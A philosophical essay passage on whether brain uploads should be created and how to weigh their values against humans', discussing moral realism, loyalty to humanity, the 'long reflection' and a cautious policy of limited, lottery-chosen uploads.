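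Whether uploads would know better depends on which beliefs help them survive. An upload who misjudged the strength of a beam would lose work when the building fell. But if it is wrong to delete short-lived copies, an upload who failed to notice this would lose nothing, while one who noticed might turn down jobs and have fewer copies. Competition might favour insight into fair dealing, because cheats lose their partners' trust. It is less likely to favour insight into what uploads owe to those who can't retaliate, such as copies about to end or biological humans without property. A moral realist should therefore trust uploads' judgment about contracts more than their judgment about deleting copies.

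She should also doubt people alive now, whose moral feelings developed partly because they helped our ancestors survive and cooperate. Agreement among minds with different histories and interests would be more convincing. For example, if uploads who profited from deletion concluded that it was wrong, that would carry more weight than the same conclusion from humans who had nothing to lose.

### If values depend on attitudes

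Other philosophers think that what is good or bad depends entirely on people's attitudes, so they have to say whose attitudes count. Hanson wrote in September 2026 that morality is collective, and that "we coordinate together to define and then enforce shared morals". That leaves open whether "we" includes uploads who do not exist yet.

Suppose everyone who will ever live gets a vote. In World B, where uploads outnumber humans a thousand to one, the uploads win and approve of having been created. If people decide against uploads, only humans vote, and they may approve of that decision just as strongly. Since the voters in each future could approve of it, we can't use their votes to decide which future to bring about.

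A person deciding today has to start from the attitudes she already has. That need not make her selfish, because most people care whether others enjoy their lives. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her, including her loyalties and projects. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, stresses that deliberation and imagination can change a person's desires. Studying the lives of uploads, as Hanson advises, might change what she wants.

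The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that, on this account, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. He thinks pain gives us a reason to relieve it because pain is bad, not because we dislike it. Grau answers that even if some reasons don't depend on what we care about, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Moral realists therefore don't have to give humans and uploads equal weight.

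### Loyalty to humanity

According to *Science and Speciesism*, only a minority of ethicists explicitly defend some form of speciesism, which usually means privileging humans over non-humans. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Williams defended favouring humans. He thought that humans matter more to us, not to the universe, which he denied has a point of view. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without needing to know anything else about them.

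The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that they would improve the universe by removing our prejudices or humanity itself. He thought people could justify resisting out of loyalty to their species, much as an ethnic group might defend its identity against another group that wanted to absorb it. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that people should be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find humanity's removal necessary to prevent much greater injustice and misery. But he said that if it were necessary, we should accept it.

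Williams distrusted judges of that kind. He argued that an observer who really took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu answered that the observer would take happiness into account too, but Grau suspects the happiness would be little consolation. People can, however, be impartial without feeling what everyone feels. A health minister can compare two vaccines without experiencing every illness each would prevent.

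Critics also ask why loyalty to a species should need no defence when loyalty to a race is plainly unacceptable, a question raised in *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes. The notes also suggest that we would not send the same help for a human in a permanent vegetative state, so facts about the individual matter too. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) say that you may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but you may not save one stranger instead of two because he is of your race. They suggest that favouring a group is justified only if the attachment to it is valuable in some way.

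Pugh and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Someone with this bias could refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to build a finer one on the same spot. Cohen wanted to keep human beings too, including some of their faults, though he allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias. Pugh and colleagues suspect the bias may be no more than a preference for whatever happens to exist. Even if it is justified, it counts mainly against replacing humans, and much less against uploads who live alongside them.

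Whether loyalty to humanity excludes uploads depends on what makes someone human. Savulescu calls species membership arbitrary, because it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the human population is made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, and he infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on genes. By the same reasoning, an upload who remembers a human childhood and misses her brother is one of us, and Williams's argument gives us a reason to rescue her if her server catches fire.

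The silicon neighbours, however, have presumably lived much as everyone else does. An upload who runs at a thousand times human speed and ends a copy every afternoon without concern has less in common with us. Grau quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita as saying that our conception of humankind is built out of our responses. We would probably still respond to a newly scanned upload as we do to other people, but perhaps not to one whose mind had gone through centuries of selection and editing.

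If uploads belong to the group that Williams defends, we can't use loyalty to humanity to choose between their values and ours. If they don't, they can appeal to loyalty too, since uploads would matter more to one another than we would to them. Each side would then have a reason to resist the other, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

### Deciding while people disagree

Some philosophers would postpone the largest choices. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critique by Felix Stocker, quotes the Global Priorities Institute's description of a period, perhaps tens of thousands of years long, in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before deciding on something as important and irreversible as spreading to the stars. Toby Ord has suggested centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long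 reflection*, MacAskill says that we are probably making deep moral mistakes that later generations will condemn, and concludes that we should highly value learning more about morality and keeping our options open.

Uploads running at a thousand times human speed could fit ten thousand years of thought into ten calendar years. But people would have to create these uploads before deciding whether to create any, and whoever selected the uploads could influence their conclusions.

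Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that the world can't stand still while people think. Within a few decades, many small local choices that push in the same direction can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the reflection might never end.

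This is a serious objection to freezing a whole society, but a weaker one to limiting a single activity, such as mass copying. Defenders of a long reflection can say that they would allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Hanson doubts that the two can be clearly separated, because almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. Some changes would still take more effort to reverse than others, though, and people could require more agreement before making the harder ones.

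Other critics doubt that people would reflect well even if they had more time. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human flaws that could spoil any amount of reflection: people have no workable moral framework, they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't realise how bad they are. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

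Another option is to let a wiser mind decide. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes this idea among people who build AI. On Teslo's reading, Alexander now favours asking a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned, meaning roughly that it shares their values. People's provincial values would still influence the outcome, because they would check the AI against those values first. Teslo doubts that they could ever be sure it was aligned, and asks at what point most of humanity gets to consent. The question of consent also applies to uploads if a few companies choose whom to scan and how often to copy them.

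Some steps in uploading are much easier to reverse than others. Nobody has to run a stored scan, though destructive scanning can't be undone for the person scanned. Once an upload is running, people can reverse her creation only by deleting her or putting her into storage. A society that began with a trillion uploads could cut that number to a thousand only by stopping nearly all of them. A cautious society might therefore begin with a thousand uploads chosen by lot, give each of them an income and the right to leave, and forbid further copying until it had heard from them. If they liked their lives, it could allow more.

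The limit on copying could lapse after ten years unless voters renewed it. This would partly answer Hanson's worry about vetoes, because a small group could not keep the limit in place by blocking its repeal. But an upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten thousand years in that time. The first thousand uploads would need a say in when the vote took place, or would have to run at about human speed until then.
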